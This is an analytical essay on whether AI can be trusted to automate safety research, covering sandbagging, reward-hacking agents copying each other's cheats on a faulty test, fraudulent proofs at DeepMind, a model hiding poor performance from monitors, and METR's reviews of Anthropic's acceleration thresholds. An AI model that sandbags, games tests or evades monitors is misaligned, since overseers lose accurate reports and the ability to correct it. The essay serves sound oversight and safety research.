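If people can't rule out that a model is scheming, one remaining option is to use it only for work they can check very thoroughly, while blocking its other opportunities to do harm. Carlsmith thinks this prospect should scare us, and that we should first look for another plan, such as slowing down. Any such arrangement should be temporary and aim to produce enough research to rule out scheming in later models.

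### Mistakes, shortcuts and sandbagging

How much checking can achieve depends on why the work is bad.

| Kind of bad work | Likely cause | What checking can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The model is mistaken | Most errors of the kind people make, fewer of other kinds |
| Plausible but shallow work | Training rewarded what reviewers liked | Little, unless a later experiment tests the conclusion |
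| Reward-seeking shortcut | The model aims for the score instead of the goal | Most cases, if someone examines the work as well as the score |
| Deliberate sandbagging | The model has a goal that good work would hinder | Bad results, but not good results that it withheld |

AI systems can make honest errors that few people would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether another model is scheming and puts "scheming" in the test file's name, which could reveal the test to that model. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might never think to look for it.

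Shallow work is harder to deal with because training can make it look better without making it sounder. Suppose a model's research contains 100 errors and reviewers catch 90 of them. Training on the reviewers' feedback removes 81 of the errors they can catch and none of the others. Reviewers now find nine errors instead of 90 and may conclude that the research is ten times as reliable, even though the ten errors they couldn't catch remain.

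A model that is sandbagging may still hand over only correct work. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report listed sandbagging on safety research first among the ways its models might contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) lists "diffuse" sandbagging, which could mean slightly disappointing work across hundreds of projects, separately from targeted sabotage, which might ruin one important result. The August Risk Report's account of misalignment, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, also includes sandbagging. In that report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents.

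Even mild sandbagging could matter a lot when time is short. In the earlier example, AI had to triple the safety researchers' output for them to finish on time. A model that could triple their output but only doubled it would make them a year late, even if every result was sound.

Anthropic says its monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging by its model Mythos 5.1. The monitoring did catch the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered, apparently to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. These results are good evidence against frequent, blatant misconduct, but much weaker evidence against diffuse sandbagging, because monitoring a model's work doesn't show whether the model could have done better. OpenAI found that Astra could hide poor performance from its monitors when told to do so.

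According to Carlsmith, whether a model can get away with sandbagging may depend on how easily people can check its work. If they can tell good work from bad, they can train the model until it does good work. A developer can also compare a model's safety work with its capability work. Excellent code for one and mediocre code for the other would be suspicious. The comparison is less helpful on open-ended questions, because alignment research may be harder, in which case an honest model would also do worse at it.

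### How cheating spreads between agents

AI agents can also pick up shortcuts from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

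When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of accepted and rejected code. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid did not have to plant the first cheat in these teams, because a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

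In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Nearly all the cheats were labeled "rejected", but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated. So a reviewer can keep bad work out of the results without stopping it from influencing other agents. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might work better than labeling them.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and two did after two warnings. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Handing the work to a new agent also seems to reduce cheating. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again. When a new agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, not far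 above the 32% among agents whose first problem had an empty record.

These findings matter for alignment research because the agents in Anthropic's April experiment also shared results and code. A developer that tested a single copy of this OpenAI model and saw it cheat 7% of the time would have badly underestimated what a team of copies might do. Developers who build trust one generation at a time should therefore test models in teams as well as individually.

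The results don't show that every team of agents will cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. Vaid cautions that the ranking of the models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. When networks of 256 agents moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule.

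Google DeepMind's research agents had a similar problem in mathematics, where checking ought to be easiest. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how fraudulent proofs spread through the system's library of accepted proofs. According to tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly before cheating helped clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. The mathematics was checkable, but the grading software had a flaw. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the fakes, warning others or filing complaints. They could not stop the cheating, which suggests that developers should give agents a quick way to get a person's attention.

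It is less clear how much agents influence one another outside experiments. Bad behaviour seems to have spread through messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another before the Hugging Face break-in. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

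### Models that stay inside the company

All these problems matter most for the models that developers use internally, because those are the models they use to automate research. Some may never be released to the public. Axios reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model it calls Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Model 2 also seems to be a better researcher. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives it a score of 62.8% for substituting for Anthropic's research staff, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

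In November, Axios published a more worrying report. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, writes that staff were debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use, offer narrower products to a limited number of outsiders, or stop training more powerful models. Neither company had announced a decision.

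The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are a small fraction of the two companies' staff. A model might also be too dangerous to release for reasons that have little to do with its motives. For example, a developer might be right to withhold from the public a model that would help any user break into a bank, and still be able to trust it with alignment experiments.

But some of the sources' claims do bear on premise 3. According to Faisal, the sources said that the most advanced models had become difficult, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control even during internal testing. This suggests that the restrictions meant to keep a capable model safe to use may already be failing, in which case the companies would have to rely more on the models' motives. It doesn't mean that the models could take over the world.

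Keeping such a model internal protects the public from people who would misuse it, but does much less to address misalignment, since the model can still influence its successors. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Of the options under discussion, only stopping the training of more powerful models would prevent the next one from being harder to control. The company would still have to decide what work to give its existing models.

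Secrecy also makes it harder to learn whether a model can be trusted. Outside researchers and millions of users soon find faults in a released model that its developer missed. Only employees and a few approved evaluators can study an internal model, so the company itself has to gather most of the evidence about its best research model, probably with that model's help.

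## Whether a developer can tell when it has crossed the threshold

A company that gathers most of the evidence about its own models also has to decide when they have made AI research dangerously fast. Premise 4 is that the company can tell when this happens and will then apply good enough safeguards. Anthropic judged its own models several times in 2026, and METR checked some of those judgements, partly from inside the company.

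### The right answer on weak evidence

Claude Mythos Preview was better than expected from the trend of Anthropic's earlier models. In April 2026, Anthropic attributed the gains to human research. In a passage of the model's system card quoted by Kwa (2026), the company wrote that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling in the pace of progress and lay mostly in engineering, not research judgement.

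AI's contribution to research is hard to separate from the researchers' own. Suppose agents test ten ideas in a week, nine fail, and a researcher develops the tenth. The researcher had the idea and saw its promise, but might have spent two months on the other nine without the agents. If Anthropic credits the gain to whoever had the idea, it will underestimate how much AI has sped up the work.

In May, METR published a review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think Anthropic had adequately supported it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented.

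Many of METR's objections concerned a survey of employees who used the model. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had found in earlier research that people are bad at answering questions like these accurately, and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

METR also found that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The omission is odd because the company replaced its old threshold with a test of acceleration that same month.

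METR accepted the conclusion for other reasons. Its own tests had found Opus 4.6 incapable of research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported using the model to automate any of them. Anthropic was therefore right, but even a weak method can easily give the right answer for a model well below the danger level, and the same survey would have been much less useful for a model close to it. Outsiders couldn't have checked the case either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including its internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

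### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's best-known figure on the subject is that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how large the real productivity gain might be, while noting that some colleagues disagree. The estimate assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's total output is the square root of their code output multiplied by the square root of all their other output, so eight times as much code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

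The overall productivity gain depends little on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If code is nearly useless without more thinking, researchers will move their time from coding to thinking. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, and the time saved would make them 2.75 times as productive overall. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers will spend almost all their time on it. Each hour of coding then needs to be only about four times as productive, and they become about three times as productive overall.

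But the extra code may be less valuable than the old code. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote more lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83 times as many. If the same is true at Anthropic, adjusting for it leaves about a 4.4-fold increase in code, which implies a productivity gain of about twofold in Kwa's more detailed model. People also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching agents work, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

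Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. The resulting gain in research speed is smaller because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which the gain in research speed is the gain in productivity to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the gain in computing power to the power of 0.45. With computing power held constant, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive speed up research by about 1.7 times. To double the pace, they would need to be about 3.5 times as productive.

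So eight times as much code could mean 1.7 times as much research, or less. A company that measured only its code output would conclude that its research had doubled long before it actually had.

Cotra, who also works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, thinks labour has to speed up much more than Kwa estimates. For better algorithms alone to double overall progress, Cotra estimates that algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or roughly four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up in labour might now be around ten times.

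Kwa estimates that researchers must be 3.5 times as productive for the pace of progress to double, while Cotra estimates 10 times. Because these estimates differ, a developer that measured productivity perfectly would still be unsure whether it had crossed a threshold defined by the pace of progress.

No one has a perfect measurement either. In March 2026, the typical respondent to an Anthropic survey reported producing four times as much with AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one interpretation, that the company would value its AI tools as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelve times.

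People have badly misjudged how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's first experiment, in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that AI now seemed to cut the time that some of the same developers took by 18%, though the uncertainty range ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. METR thought the true gain could be much higher, because some developers were withholding the tasks on which AI helped them most or declining to take part. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, so experiments that compare work with and without AI become less reliable as AI developers come to need them more.

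### What Anthropic told the public in August

In its second Risk Report, published on August 14, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, found "noticeably less conviction" behind the rating and noted that the company's best task-based tests had saturated. Models now score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer show that a model is below a dangerous level, as they could when models failed them.

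In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

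Both versions could be honest, since someone can believe a number is probably below two and still admit it might not be. But the public version left out the doubt. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any such estimate, and METR suggested it would have been more informative to call the result roughly two. METR also concluded, in a passage quoted by Chan and Huamani, that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

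Anthropic has a reasonable commercial and safety argument for hiding how it speeds up research, because the details could help competitors do the same. But that argument doesn't justify failing to admit that a doubling was plausible. The admission would have told the public that Anthropic might already have crossed its own threshold, and competitors would have learned very little from it.

In its November 5 review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning threshold should come some time before serious danger. But the threshold is of little use as a warning if people only learn later that models have crossed it.

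Anthropic could have had more outside scrutiny sooner. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in August that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the Risk Report but had not.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's other document that day was the most thorough outside study so far of how much AI is speeding up a frontier company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff to the study between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica notes that they could not freely search Anthropic's systems or use its unreleased models.

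They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were not unanimous, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Their main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic had made about as much progress in the past twelve months as it would previously have made in two years. METR's estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the data.

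When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic had understated its models' earlier scores, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. In that case, Anthropic was probably well below a doubling. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the lower figure would understate Anthropic's progress and it may have reached a doubling. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

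The estimate also depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. The internal models don't fit that pattern. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in one of Anthropic's system cards. Outsiders who tested every released model would therefore have got a lower estimate than Anthropic did.

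METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

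#### What METR could not publish

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens by disclosing that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow further acceleration. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are also missing. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could speed up other developers.

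Redaction poses a dilemma because the best evidence that a company has found a faster way to do AI research is often a description of the method. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the study at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A less confrontational solution would be a government evaluator who could read everything but report only a verdict. The public would still have to trust the evaluator, as it now has to trust METR, but the company would no longer choose what the evaluator could tell people.

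Even with the full evidence, METR could not resolve every question. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude for the work. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising redactions. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism, so the fact that METR published these criticisms makes its other findings more credible.

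As part of the study, METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capability and safety research, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The split would have been some of the best evidence available on whether automation is speeding up safety research as much as capability research.

### Twice as fast as what?

Under the July version of its policy, Anthropic crosses the speed threshold only if capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, at double each of two baseline rates. One is the fastest sustained rate it achieved before AI contributed significantly. The other is the rate it would expect now without significant help from AI. METR's 1.9 doesn't correspond exactly to either.

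METR averaged over about 19 months, which can hide a change of pace. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it studied, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On those three measures, reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as other models.

Suppose Anthropic's models improved at one unit a month for the first 12 months of METR's baseline period and at two units a month for the last seven, as the company switched to reasoning models. The average would be about 1.4 units a month. Progress at 1.9 times that average would be 2.6 units a month, which is only 1.3 times the faster rate. If the faster rate lasted long enough to count as a baseline, Anthropic would be far from doubling it.

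The comparison could also understate the speedup. If AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research by 20% during the baseline period, a pace of 1.9 times the baseline average would be nearly 2.3 times the pace without AI.

#### How much of the acceleration is AI's

The estimated pace without AI depends on how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have raised it to 1.18. AI has then multiplied the pace by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, which is less than a doubling.

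If AI's share of the acceleration is *a* and the current pace is *p* times the old one, the pace without AI would be 1 + (1 − *a*)(*p* − 1) times the old one. The current pace is at least twice the pace without AI only if *p* is at least 2*a*/(2*a* − 1).

| AI's share of the acceleration | How much AI multiplies the pace, if the total is 1.9 | Total needed for AI to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
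| 100% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 6 |
| 50% | 1.3 | No total is enough |

These figures assume that AI made no difference during the baseline period and that its share stays the same as the pace rises. Under these assumptions, the threshold is sensitive to that share, which METR could only guess. Lowering the share from 80% to 60% raises the total pace needed from 2.7 to 6.

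A company could be improving its models five times as fast as before, with AI responsible for 60% of the acceleration, and still be below the threshold. Anthropic chose this definition to detect the start of a runaway cycle, and acceleration from extra staff or money is less likely to lead to further acceleration. But governments and safety researchers would have just as little time to adapt, whatever the cause of the acceleration.

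### The verdict on Mythos 5.2

In November, Anthropic judged that its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was also below the threshold for automated research. The week METR published its findings, the company had warned prospective investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the test for dramatic acceleration.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold. In Cotra's summary, progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI has to be a plausible cause. METR found progress about twice as fast and thought AI was the main cause, so on this reading both conditions hold. Mowshowitz found the doubling unsurprising and consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic have been saying for some time.

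The best defence of Anthropic's verdict is that Cotra's summary leaves out the other baseline. On METR's central figures, AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.6, while the policy requires a doubling. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold concerns capabilities as a whole. Models may be improving more slowly at messy work that can't be graded automatically, and METR is unsure how closely its index tracks what models can do in the real world. The 1.4 from the wider comparison also supports the verdict. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must also think further acceleration likely, but this condition does little to support the verdict because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent such acceleration.

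This evidence reasonably supports "probably not yet", but is much weaker support for "no". METR's interval for the pace runs up to 2.8, which would be enough even if AI's share were only 80%. METR also based its view partly on evidence it could not publish, so the figures above may not be the strongest ones. Anthropic counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. A company that tells investors it may imminently meet a test is close to expecting to meet it, although "may" leaves room for doubt and companies tend to list every risk in these filings.

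Anthropic would do better to treat the threshold as crossed until it can rule this out. OpenAI took a similar approach in August, when it tightened security because it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical cybersecurity abilities. Acting too early would also do less harm than acting too late. Anthropic would be doing security and monitoring work that it already plans to do, only sooner, since crossing the threshold would require it to pause only in unusual circumstances. If it acts too late, a model will have spent months speeding up the development of its successors without those protections.

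Almost everyone underestimated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic was closer than many outsiders. In September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

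Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

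In an interview published by The News International on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. His statement and the October analysis can both be true. The gains may have come after the analysis, or AI may be doing much of the work while progress continues at its old rate because improvements are getting harder to find. In the second case, Google DeepMind would be below its acceleration level, which requires progress to have sped up from historical rates.

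But an executive talking to a journalist may also mean something looser by "self-improvement" than the company's analysts do, and has some reason to make its progress sound impressive. A safety team that wants to keep a model below a threshold may be tempted to understate that progress. Google DeepMind explained away a model that beat the trend, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. Both explanations may be right, but a company can find some reason other than AI for almost any single good model. Its explanation is more credible if it said in advance how large a gain the extra computing power should produce.

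METR's eleven-week study covered only Anthropic. A similar study at Google DeepMind could test whether the trend on its index remains steady when unreleased models are included, since including them changed the trend at Anthropic.

OpenAI's High level for self-improvement depends on how much a model helps each researcher. OpenAI's "research intern" and its agents, which run for about three workdays for every human workday, suggest that its models are somewhere near that level, though running time is an even worse measure of useful work than lines of code. No comparable evidence suggests that they are near the Critical level, which requires a superhuman research agent or a sustained fivefold increase in the pace of progress.

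Outsiders have also begun to examine OpenAI from the inside, mainly to test its safeguards. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on an exercise there and found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected the system in everyday use, but METR has not verified this. Such exercises help establish whether safeguards would hold once a model reached a threshold, but not how much AI has sped up OpenAI's research. Checking that would require the kind of private data METR saw at Anthropic.

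### How long it takes to find out

METR's verdict on Anthropic's July 15 models came out 16 weeks later. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made more than seven months of ordinary progress before the public learned that those models might have crossed the threshold. At the pace OpenAI associates with its Critical level, 16 weeks is enough time for four generations of models.

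Evaluators could work faster with permanent access, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised. Some delay would remain, because a change in the rate of progress shows up only after several models. Even with a year of data, METR's interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, with Anthropic's threshold of 2 near the middle. Waiting for a narrower interval would let the acceleration continue for longer.

A company could get an earlier warning from figures that need no historical baseline. One is the share of research tasks that Claude leads, which had reached 26% by August. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and expects that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating it by the end of that year. But trends like this often change pace, and a count of tasks gives a minor clean-up job the same weight as the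 design of a training run. Anthropic could reduce the weighting problem by reporting the most important parts of training separately, since its researchers already see early signs of progress there.
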